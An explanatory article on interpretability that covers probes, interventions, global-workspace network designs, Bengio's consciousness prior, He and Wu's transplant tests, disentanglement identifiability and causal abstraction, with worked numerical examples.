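# Explaining AI systems through their high-level internal states

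## What an accessible, structured high-level state is

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of numerical steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The finished network can work well even if its makers don't know why it gave one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers try to find out why. One approach is to look for a small part of the network's internal state that represents things people have names for, such as the animal in a photograph, the topic of a conversation, or the half-finished result of a sum. If such a part exists and the output depends on it, a person could explain the output by naming what that part contains, without having to interpret the billions of other numbers.

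### Layers and activations

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for an input is called an activation. Activations change with the input while the weights stay the same, so finding out what the network has computed about a particular photograph or sentence means examining its activations.

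Most language models today are transformers, networks that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from that list and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the list holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and that a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token at the last. Anything the model works out along the way has to be held in the list at the layers in between.

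Researchers say that a network represents a thing in the world when some pattern in its activations varies reliably with that thing. The pattern is often a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of all the activations, and rarely a single activation. It is called a "learned representation" because training produced it, not a designer.

A high-level state is the part of a network's activations that represents things like objects, topics, plans and intermediate results. Much of what a network represents is of interest only to specialists. Gurnee and colleagues contrast low-level bookkeeping, such as the length in characters of a line of text, with entities like the Golden Gate Bridge, psychological states like desperation, and knowledge of the situation, such as that the conversation is a test. The boundary is blurry and depends partly on what a person wants to know. Gurnee and colleagues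 count part of speech as bookkeeping, for example, but "adjective" is a human concept, and one that matters to a grammar teacher.

### Accessible to whom?

"Accessible" can mean that an outside observer can read the state, that the system can report it in its own output, or that the rest of the system's computation can use it. People shift between these meanings. *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), distinguishes the last two. One routine in a program has computational access to another when it can use the other's results. Public access requires the programmer to add a print-out routine and connect it to whatever the public is to see. Dennett compares this to the White House, where Secretary of State Kissinger had a great deal of information that Press Secretary Nessen, the public's only channel, did not. (Dennett's third kind, the access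 a conscious person has to her own experience, is a separate matter.) An outside observer can also copy a network's activations and analyse them without using a print-out routine.

Outside observers usually read a network's internal state with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the network depends on it. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a language model had picked the wrong candidate answer, and trained a probe on the final layer to predict the right one. In one setting the probe reached an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, so the final layer contained information about the right answer that the model's output did not reflect.

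Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced parts of the activations in image models that count objects and checked whether the prediction changed. Replacing the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing activations no longer had any effect. Whether the count is readable depends on the probe, and a more flexible one might have recovered more from the middle layers.

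Systems often use information without reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one ("unacceptable"), but the label "adjective" did not appear in the J-space, the part of the activations that they link to what the model is disposed to put into words. When they asked the model what part of speech would come next, the label appeared there. Humans do this too. In Dennett's example, parts of the visual system use signals from the inner ear without the person knowing.

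Reports can also fail to match the computation they describe. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recall an earlier finding that a language model's account of how it did an addition has little to do with how it got the sum. Some part of the computation must have access to whatever the report expresses in order to produce its words, but that part need not be the one that did the adding.

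For some purposes, it is enough to know that information can be read from a model's internal state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy, which is a privacy concern whether or not the model ever uses the speaker's identity. But someone who wants to explain an output also needs to know whether the model used that information to produce it.

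### What an explanation has to deliver

The word "interpretable" does not help much in specifying what more is needed. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used the word in several senses and seldom specified which. Lipton sorted these into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. A model can be transparent because a person could carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), because each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or because the training procedure is well understood (algorithmic transparency).

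A person can't work through the computation of a network with billions of weights. Explaining the network through a high-level state assumes partial decomposability, meaning that the parts have meanings at one stage of the computation, though the steps before and after may remain opaque. Lipton's caution that a clear label on a part doesn't establish what the part does also applies here. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

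Philosophers and psychologists studied what people want from an explanation long before computer scientists did. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed that work and concluded that explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why P happened (the fact) nearly always means why P happened instead of some Q that she expected (the foil). One of his examples is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" is fine if the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

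This makes the task easier because an explanation only has to cover the differences between the two cases, not every cause of P. But people often leave the foil unstated, which makes the task harder. Van Bouwel and Weber, philosophers whom Miller cites, also deny that every why-question has a foil. A person may simply be curious how a thing came about, and then only an unbroken causal chain will answer the question. A high-level state is only one stage in that chain, so it answers this kind of question badly and contrastive questions much better.

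Answering the contrastive question requires knowing what would have changed the output. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) makes this part of its definition, calling a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature changes the output and can reliably modify that response. This standard is weaker than simulatability, because anyone who can simulate a model can predict the effect of a change, but the reverse isn't always true. Applying the standard to a network's internal state requires altering part of the state and observing the output, since a probe's accuracy doesn't establish how the output would change.

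### What structure adds

A structured state has separate parts with known roles, and different kinds of structure support different kinds of explanation. Without that structure, an observer can still copy a full activation of, say, four thousand numbers into another run and see the output change. But saying that the output changed because those numbers changed is not a useful explanation.

The simplest kind of accessible, structured state is a set of named variables, each with a fixed meaning. Weld and Bansal discuss a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up separate terms for factors such as age and asthma. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, which doctors would find implausible. The likely reason was that asthma patients with pneumonia got prompt and aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. Because asthma had its own term, a doctor could spot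 the problem and set the term to zero. If the pattern had been hidden in a mixture of four thousand numbers, it would have gone on lowering the risk scores of people who needed treatment.

Variables of this kind become ambiguous when a scene contains several things. If there are two cyclists, an observer cannot tell from "turning: yes" and "cyclist: yes" which one is turning. A state made of objects with properties has a separate entry for each cyclist, so the observer can use it to answer questions such as why the car braked for the near cyclist and not the far one.

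Symbolic systems with rules also represent the steps between facts. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces this line of work back to the first expert systems, which applied hand-written rules and could print the ones that had led to a decision. Users could see each inference but not the program's general goal or strategy, which later systems tried to show. Some modern solvers can also explain why a problem has no solution by identifying a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, and they suggest which to relax. Čyras and colleagues nonetheless refuse to call modern systems explainable just because they are symbolic, which seems right, since a proof ten thousand steps long is hardly easier to understand than a vector.

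Language models deal with any subject, so no fixed list of variables would fit them. Researchers instead look for a sparse set of concepts, represented by thousands of directions of which only a few are active at once. An activation is then roughly the sum of those few. A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. This gives a short list of the concepts present, and an experimenter can remove one or swap it for another. However, the features may not affect what the model does, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that neither accurate rebuilding nor readable features guarantee that they do.

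### A bird classifier with three concepts

In this invented example, a structured state yields a contrastive answer. A classifier assigns 1 (present) or 0 (absent) to each of three named concepts in a photograph: blue plumage, black cap and crest. It then computes a score for each of three species and outputs the species with the highest score.

- indigo bunting = 3 × blue − 2 × crest
- chickadee = 1 − blue + 2 × cap
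- blue jay = 3 × blue + 3 × crest − 1

For one photograph, the state is blue = 1, cap = 0, crest = 0. The bunting scores 3, the chickadee 0 and the jay 2, so the output is "indigo bunting". The table lists the scores for that state and for the three states that differ from it in one value.

| State | Bunting | Chickadee | Jay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as computed | 3 | 0 | 2 | indigo bunting |
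| blue set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | chickadee |
| cap set to 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | indigo bunting |
| crest set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | blue jay |

The output is "bunting" rather than "chickadee" because the bird is blue. Without the blue, the output becomes "chickadee". Adding a black cap narrows the bunting's lead over the chickadee from 3 to 1 but doesn't change the output. Miller describes a formal account of causation, due to Halpern and Pearl, on which a cause must actually be present, must be necessary for the outcome, and must contain nothing superfluous. The explanation "because it is blue and has no black cap" fails the last condition, since the bird would be labeled a bunting even with the cap.

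If we ask instead why the output is a bunting and not a blue jay, the answer is that the bird has no crest. Colour is irrelevant here, because subtracting the jay's score from the bunting's leaves 1 − 5 × crest, which has no term for blue. The same state and output therefore have two different explanations, and each would be the wrong answer to the other question.

This state also can't handle some foils. Weld and Bansal imagine a user who wonders why a picture of an indigo bunting wasn't labelled as denim trousers. A good answer would mention wings and a beak, but the classifier has no concept of either.

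### The system's own state or a stand-in

Flipping a concept in the table changes the classifier's own calculation, because the classifier computes its output from only the three concepts. Models built this way are called concept bottleneck models. Another approach fits a simpler model to the original system's behaviour without examining its internals. Lipton describes one such method, which trains a separate sparse linear model to explain the original model's decisions on inputs close to a given input.

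Suppose someone fits a model with three weights, for blue, cap and crest, to an opaque bird classifier that relies on whether the background is a meadow or a garden feeder. If every bunting in the collection sits in a meadow, the fitted model could match the classifier's labels on every photograph and still give a false reason for each. Comparing the two sets of labels would not reveal the error without a photograph of a bunting at a feeder.

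*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes much the same distinction, between how a model functions and how it behaved. Stand-ins have the advantage that they work on whatever system currently performs best, without reducing its accuracy. But they have a poor record on faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches the process that produced the output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few cases in which explanations made after the fact are consistently faithful, and it is also sceptical of probes. A probe is itself a fitted model, but it is fitted to the network's activations, so an experimenter can alter what the probe found and see whether the output changes.

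### Four questions for every result

The first question about any high-level state is whether its labels fit its contents, because a label can be wrong even when every prediction made from it is right. *Beyond Decodability* describes a probe for grammatical category that may instead detect individual words, and get the category right only because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. In the bird classifier, the number labelled "blue plumage" might respond to blue sky.

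Only interventions can show whether the state drives the output, and the answer may change from one layer to the next, as in the counting models.

A state's coverage is how much of what determines the output it includes. The three bird concepts have complete coverage by construction, but we can't assume this of a state found in a trained network. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, so at least 90% lies outside it. These percentages don't measure coverage, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output.

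Finally, an explanation may accurately describe a state that really drives the output and still not help a doctor or a driver judge when to rely on the system. Asking people whether they found the explanation convincing won't show whether it helps, because merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, as Weld and Bansal note from earlier psychological work.

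## Bengio's proposal of a small state that a system can report

In the bird classifier, a designer chose the three concepts and made the output depend on them. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, proposed in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) that a network could learn its own concepts and work with only a few at a time, few enough to put into a sentence. The "prior" in the title is an assumption that a designer builds into a learning system before it sees any data. The equations below follow the paper's December 2019 revision. The paper contains no experiments, so its claims about explanations are predictions.

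The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialised modules that work largely on their own, and information becomes conscious when attention selects it and broadcasts it to the other modules through a shared space of fixed capacity. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats attention as the policy for admitting information to that space, and working memory as the ability to hold and manipulate information there. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later proposed that neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, describe the signature of this broadcast in brain recordings, an all-or-none activation of many regions called ignition. Bengio adopts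 the limited capacity and the broadcast but sets aside the self and subjective experience. By "conscious" he means whatever a person can report in language.

### From an observation to a sentence

Suppose an agent is watching a tower of blocks near the edge of a table. (Bengio suggests falling blocks as a test case but doesn't work the case through.) At each moment t the agent receives an observation x_t, here a camera image, and a network F combines it with the previous state to produce a full representation:

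h_t = F(x_t, h_{t−1})

Bengio calls h_t the unconscious state. It is very large. In the example, it would cover the colour and position of every block, the shadows and the table. He wants F to "disentangle" these factors, so that a simple transformation of h_t can extract one of them, such as how far the top block sticks out.

Attention then selects a handful of elements from h_t to form the conscious state c_t:

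c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, m_{t−1}, z_t)

The selection depends on the previous conscious state, a memory m of earlier ones and random noise z, so the same scene can lead to different thoughts. A second function, m_t = M(m_{t−1}, c_t), determines what the memory stores. In the example, the conscious state c_t might hold the two elements "the top block sticks out too far" and "the tower will land on the floor". Each element has a key, which works like a variable's name, and a value. For the second element, the key is "where the tower lands" and the value is "floor".

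A few moments later the agent can check the thought. A verifier network takes the present full state and a conscious state from k steps ago, and outputs one number:

V(h_t, c_{t−k})

The number could be the estimated probability that the earlier thought is true. It should be high if the blocks now lie on the floor and low if they lie on the table. The keys let the system match a prediction with its outcome even when the two values differ. Training on such predictions also changes F, which learns to represent things the agent can predict. Nobody could predict the image pixel by pixel, since a tiny difference in the push scatters the blocks differently, but it is much easier to predict whether they end up on the table or the floor.

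The last step turns the conscious state into words:

u_t = U(c_t, u_{t−1})

U is another network, and u_t is what the agent says, for instance "The tower is going to fall off the table."

### Why this might give explanations

Bengio expected the last step to be easy because a conscious state, like a sentence, involves only a few concepts. He also thought language could help with training. If a human teacher describes the scene and the learner has to map between the description and its own conscious state in both directions, the elements of that state are more likely to correspond to single words or phrases. Such an agent could tell people about its high-level state, which he thought would address the common complaint that deep networks offer no explanations.

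Bengio cautioned that the conscious state is generally richer than the sentence, so the mapping U from state to sentence loses information. He added that visual imagery is hard to put into words and that two listeners may interpret the same sentence differently.

Choosing an objective for attention was a bigger problem. The system can train its predictor and representation by picking some elements B, using them to predict later elements A, and maximising log P(A|B). But if the same objective also trained the attention, the system would learn to pick trivial pairs, such as a table's colour now and a second later. Bengio suggested using the agent's actual reward on its tasks, perhaps with a term that favours variety in what it attends to, and otherwise left the question open.

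Bengio writes that the conscious elements strongly influence action, but his equations don't require the action to depend on c_t alone. An agent could act on a detail in h_t that never entered c_t, even if U described c_t accurately. In the terms of the previous section, c_t might have poor coverage.

### Why a few concepts should be enough

The 2019 revision ties the small size of c_t to a claim about the world. Bengio assumes that the joint distribution of high-level variables, meaning the probability of every combination of their values, has the form of a sparse factor graph. For a set S of variables, this means

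P(S) = f_1(S_1) × f_2(S_2) × … / Z

where each factor f_j depends only on a small subset S_j of the variables, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are more than a million combinations, and a full table needs a number for each. Thirty factors of three variables each would need only 240.

Bengio adds that most factors should be strong. For example, one factor might link "the top block sticks out too far" with "the tower falls". Suppose it equals 20 when both statements are true or both are false, and 1 otherwise. If the block sticks out too far, and no other factor involves falling, the probability of a fall is 20/21, or about 95%. If the factor equaled 1.1 instead of 20, the probability would be about 52%, so the factor would be of little use. Bengio uses the language of physics, in which probable combinations have low energy and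 a strong factor makes a deep dip in the energy.

This assumption differs from a common one in disentangling research, that the underlying variables are independent of each other. Bengio's counterexample is "fork" and "knife", which are separate concepts but tend to occur together. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he wrote with Anirudh Goyal, argues that if the graph is sparse, attention has to bring together only the variables in one factor or a few neighbouring ones at each step of reasoning. A small conscious state would then be enough, provided the system can go through many such states in sequence.

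Bengio supports the prior by pointing to language and hand-written knowledge bases, where each statement links few concepts and is usually informative. This evidence is suggestive, but people may keep sentences short because long ones are hard to follow, whatever the world is like. He calls the prior one of many tools for finding good concepts, and he doesn't settle the mathematical question of whether such assumptions can determine the concepts uniquely.

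Six years later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the sparse structure again in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a "Scientist AI", a safer system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories in the form of sparse causal models, each made of many simple mechanisms that involve only a few variables. The other part, a neural network they call the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over the theories and over unobserved causes. They expect the theories to be readable because training would favour compact ones, as science does.

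Bengio and colleagues make no such claim for the answers. People rarely ask about an effect while supplying all of its causes, and the exact calculation over the missing causes usually takes too much computation, so a neural network has to approximate it. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a stream by quick intuition that she couldn't put into words. They want users to be able to ask for more detail on any part of a justification. They would also score explanations by whether their statements are jointly probable and by how much those statements reduce uncertainty about the answer. An explanation could score well on both even if the inference machine reached its answer some other way.

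The plan also addresses how the variables are named. A network trained on text learns what people write, which isn't always true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system treat "X is true" as one possible cause of "someone wrote X", along with others such as the author's intentions, and separately estimate the probability that X is true. They rely on the preference for compact theories to distinguish X being true from someone writing it. This is still a research plan, and no trained system has shown whether the variable labelled "true" would track the truth.

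### Networks with a built-in workspace

Other researchers built the selection and broadcast steps that Bengio proposed. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) applied Bengio's consciousness prior to graphs. One layer computes a rich representation of the full graph, and attention moves step by step through a few selected nodes and edges, which stand for the conscious thought.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, with Bengio among the authors, gave a set of specialist modules a small shared memory. In a transformer each position in the input acts as a specialist. Ordinarily every position exchanges information directly with every other, so the cost grows with the square of their number. With the workspace, the specialists first compete to write to a few memory slots M:

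M ← softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from the current contents of the slots, and the keys K and values V come from the specialists. The products of queries and keys, scaled by the key length d, give each specialist a score for each slot, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a stricter version, only the k highest-scoring specialists can write to the slots. Every specialist then reads from the slots by the same kind of matching and adds the result to its own state. The amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the number of specialists.

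The limit on the workspace's size seems to matter. On a task of predicting the paths of bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues measured how cleanly the model kept different balls apart, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.276 without a workspace, 0.154 with two slots, 0.915 with five and 0.351 with ten. After moving from one Atari game to another, the version with a workspace did better than the version without it, with a median ratio between 1.11 and 1.13. On a video task that involved tracking an object that other objects sometimes cover, the gain was slight, at 71.3% against 70.8%, with a spread of about 0.4 points on each.

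Goyal and colleagues also report a "more interpretable division of labor". In a model that draws rows of handwritten digits, one of the four modules was active for every pixel when there was no workspace. With a workspace, one module handled digits near the centre of each column and two handled different parts of the background. Their maps show where each module was active, but not what passed through the workspace or what any slot stood for.

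VanRullen and Kanai proposed a different design, in which separately trained networks for vision, language, movement and so on share a common space. The system would learn to translate between the networks' formats by being trained to recover the original after translating it into another format and back. Attention would decide which networks connect to the space, but very surprising inputs would always get in.

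This design could let a system report the contents of the shared space in words, since whatever enters the space is translated into the language network's format. But VanRullen and Kanai point out that the language network uses the translation only if it is connected to the space at the time. They also expect the shared space to have at least about as many dimensions as each network's own space, so it would be far larger than Bengio's handful of concepts, and a person could not simply read its contents directly.

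### What a workspace carries

A network can have a workspace without using it as its designers intended. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, object that researchers have judged trained workspaces by performance, transfer to new tasks and ablation, none of which shows what information the workspace carries. Ablation here means cutting the channel to see how much accuracy falls.

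He and Wu give the example of asking where the football is, which requires knowing who holds it and where that person is. One module, the source, can read who holds each object, and another, the receiver, can read where each person is. The source might send the holder's name, "Jeff", and the receiver would look up Jeff's location. They call this recombination. If the source can also read the locations, it might instead work out the whole answer and send "room" for the receiver to pass on, which they call relay. The network answers correctly in both cases and fails in both when the channel is cut. The difference matters for explanation because under relay the workspace holds only the answer and doesn't show how the network reached it.

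He and Wu distinguish the two by copying a message from one input into another. In the original input, Jeff holds the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. The donor input gives the football to Bill and puts him in the kitchen. After the message is copied, a receiver that ignores it answers "room", one that relays it answers "kitchen", and one that combines it with its own memory answers "hospital", which they call the hybrid answer. Researchers often copy activations between inputs in this way, but the relayed and hybrid answers are usually the same word, so the result doesn't show whether the receiver relayed the message or combined it with its memory.

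The transplant is one of four tests, each of which rules out an explanation that the one before leaves open:

- Set the broadcast to zero, to see whether the network depends on it.
- Transplant a message, to see whether the receiver ignores, relays or recombines it.
- Change only the receiver's queries to its own memory, to see how the message acts.
- Send one message to several receivers, to see whether each uses it with its own knowledge.

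He and Wu first tried the transplant on four small networks whose design fixed where the computation happened. It gave the correct verdict in all 4,096 cases.

Their main model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), is a language model with 6.9 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Each input describes four objects, four people and four places. One of its four modules reads only who holds what, another reads only who is where, and the other two read nothing and just compete for the workspace. For each word of the answer the modules go through four rounds. In each round r, every module e writes a packet of numbers p_e, and the broadcast b for the next round is a weighted mixture of the packets:

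b^{r+1} = Σ_e π_e^r p_e^r

The weights π come from a learned competition that includes the option of sending nothing. The output depends directly only on the receiver's state, what the receiver has read from its own memory, the question, and the answer so far, so a message can affect the output only through what the receiver does with it. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers and never specified what it should broadcast.

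Four such models answered 98% of new two-fact questions correctly. When the broadcast was set to zero, they answered 24% correctly, while accuracy on one-fact questions fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. An ideal guesser using only the receiver's memory would get 46 to 53% of the two-fact questions right, so the models had come to depend on the workspace more than the design required.

One transplanted packet produced the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, compared with 9 without it. He and Wu then left the transplanted packet in place but restored the receiver's original queries, and the original output returned in 2,047 cases. When they instead kept the original packet and installed only the altered queries, they got the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The packet therefore changes whose record the receiver looks up. In a variant with three receivers, which stored people's locations,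 colours and access rights, one packet produced all three hybrid answers together in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it.

The content of a packet can also almost be named in words. Each packet has one part built from word representations and another for general control signals. Transplanting the word part alone gave the hybrid answer in 1,741 cases, compared with 41 for the control part alone. But He and Wu designed the packets to contain word representations, so this is weak evidence that an unconstrained workspace would hold such readable content.

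Recombination isn't guaranteed either. Another pair of models differed only in their training data, and in both the source could read both memories. In one of the two, He and Wu randomised the receiver's records during training, so only the source could compute the answer. The table compares this pair with the main models. For this pair, the transplant covered all three packets that the receiver's module could read.

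| Models | Correct, workspace on | Correct, workspace off | Donor's answer after transplant | Hybrid answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models (2,048 cases) | 2,006 | 488 | 20 | 1,990 |
| Receiver's records randomised (512 cases) | 511 | 45 | 511 | 0 |
| Same design, records intact (512 cases) | 512 | 121 | 0 | 512 |

The models in the last two rows have similar accuracy and ablation results, and a standard transplant moved both to the donor's answer every time. Only the version of the transplant with three possible answers showed that one model relays and the other recombines. Randomising the records in just a quarter of the two-fact training examples was enough to produce relay. All four models that He and Wu trained this way relayed most or all of the answers.

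A third kind of model hardly used its broadcast. It too had four modules, a competition and a broadcast, but one module could read every record, and the output could draw on the workspace directly. Two such models answered every question on a similar task. Setting the broadcast to zero or replacing it with a donor's changed none of 2,048 outputs, because the module that could read every record had looked up both facts itself. These models had every part that global workspace theory lists, so checking only for those parts would not have shown how little they used the broadcast.

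He and Wu also trained two small models with memory slots in the style of Goyal and colleagues. A single packet produced the hybrid answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases, but three packets together produced it in 432 and 416, about as often as the models were right on the hybrid input. These models do recombine, but they spread the message over several writes. Nobody has run the test on the video and Atari models, so it's still unclear what their workspaces carried.

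Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the readers and trained them with the workspace off half the time. With the workspace switched off, the models then lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. A transplant still changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

Ordinary language models have many such routes, even those where workspace-like representations seem to have arisen without design. The test can still work on these models if the experimenter knows which activations carry the message and what reads them. He and Wu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer, which first answered a question with a name and then looked the name up in a table of locker codes. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers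 from 12 to 71 out of 128. They could locate that representation because the model had just written the name out.

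## Theory of matching a network's state to human concepts

Bengio left open whether his assumptions could determine a network's concepts uniquely. Suppose one network, trained on photographs of discs, learns one number for size and another for brightness, while a second learns two numbers that each mix size and brightness. If both fit the photographs equally well, the photographs give no reason to prefer the first pair. Statisticians call underlying variables identifiable when the data and the assumptions fix them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering them or measuring them in other units.

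### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable without further assumptions. In its setting, some underlying factors z are drawn at random, an observation x is generated from them, and the learner is given only x. The learner's representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the learned numbers.

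The disc example is enough to show the core of the proof. Let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, and suppose they are independent standard Gaussian variables, meaning bell-shaped with average 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². A rotation also preserves area, so u₁ and u₂ have the same density as z₁ and z₂, and they too are independent standard Gaussians. A second model can therefore sample u₁ and u₂ first, compute the size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the brightness as (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and then draw the disc. Both models generate every photograph with the same probability, so more photographs won't help tell them apart.

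The two descriptions still differ in meaning. A disc with size 1 and brightness 1 has u = (0, 1.41). If it grows to size 2 at the same brightness, u becomes (0.71, 2.12). Both numbers change, and neither corresponds to size alone.

The theorem covers any two or more independent variables that have a density. For these there are infinitely many invertible recodings f that preserve the distribution and satisfy

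∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

almost everywhere, which means that every new variable depends on every old one. Gaussians aren't special here. One can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image collections. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. They stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that a learning method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure.

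### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Labels are the most direct way to tell the two descriptions apart. If someone records the size of a few hundred discs, z₁ will match the records and neither u₁ nor u₂ will. Interventions can also distinguish the descriptions, without anyone measuring size. Suppose an experimenter dims the disc, and we know that this changes a single underlying factor. Dimming changes only z₂ in the original description but both u₁ and u₂ in the rotated one, so we can rule out the rotated description.

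Time can help as well. Suppose each factor evolves on its own in a video, and size changes slowly while brightness flickers. Let the correlation between one frame and the next be 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness. The rotated variables are uncorrelated within a frame, but across frames

E[u₁(t) u₂(t+1)] = (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4

so u₁ now helps to predict u₂ a moment later, contrary to the assumption that each factor evolves on its own. If both correlations were 0.9, the result would be zero and this check would not distinguish the two descriptions.

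Bengio's factor graphs assume sparsity, which favours variables that give fewer dependencies. The disc's outline depends only on z₁ and the shade at its centre only on z₂, which makes two dependencies. In terms of u, both features depend on both variables, which makes four. A learner that prefers fewer dependencies will therefore choose z, which would be wrong if the real causes were u₁ and u₂.

More recent work combines such assumptions. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, lists six properties that a state inferred from a sequence of observations might have. It should predict the future, stay compact, evolve smoothly, remain compatible with the observations, ignore nuisances such as the type of scanner, and have some specified structure. The prediction requirement, for example, is

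p(future | z_t) = p(future | everything observed up to t)

Quellec argues that enough constraints together can make a state identifiable, depending on the data and the kind of model. The disc example suggests that identifiability depends largely on the structural constraint. If the networks that read the state can undo a rotation, rotating the state does not change its predictions, compactness, smoothness, fit to the observations or independence from nuisances. The argument from video succeeded only because it also made a structural assumption, that each factor evolves separately.

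*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same theory to trained networks. Researchers often call a feature "semantically meaningful" without giving a criterion. Identifiability theory offers testable criteria, such as statistical independence, a response to interventions, or stability across domains. None of these determines what to call a feature, so even when the data and assumptions single out z₁, a person still has to look at the discs and notice that it tracks size.

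### Causal abstraction

A variable can be identifiable from the data and still play no part in a network's output. Causal abstraction is a standard for saying that a network really carries out a computation over named variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it for a low-level system L, such as a network, and a high-level model H, such as a short algorithm. A map τ translates the state of L into values for the variables of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H abstracts L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

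τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Altering the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating the alteration first and running the algorithm with it.

For a small invented case, take a network that adds three numbers a, b and c. Its hidden layer has two activations, and its output is the first of them:

h₁ = a + b + c  and  h₂ = a + b − c

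The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The map is S = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/2. For the input (1, 2, 4), the activations are (7, −1), S is 3 and the output is 7. For the input (3, 5, 3), S is 8. To put this S into the first run and leave c at 4, an experimenter sets the activations to (8 + 4, 8 − 4) = (12, 4), and the network outputs 12. The algorithm also returns 12 under the same change. Copying only h₁ from the second run would give 11, because h₁ depends on c as well as S.

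The same network fails the test for an algorithm that first adds b and c. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) produce identical hidden-layer activations, but b + c is 6 for the first and 5 for the second, so no map from those activations can recover b + c.

An abstraction may ignore details. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal exactly when the two inputs match, so the map turns them into a single yes-or-no variable, "x₁ equals x₂", and drops the size of the difference. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relates this to identifiability by considering groups of variables. An existing abstraction carries over when a network's variables are recoded invertibly, so a concept that depends on a whole group of variables can be preserved even if a learner mixes the variables within that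 group.

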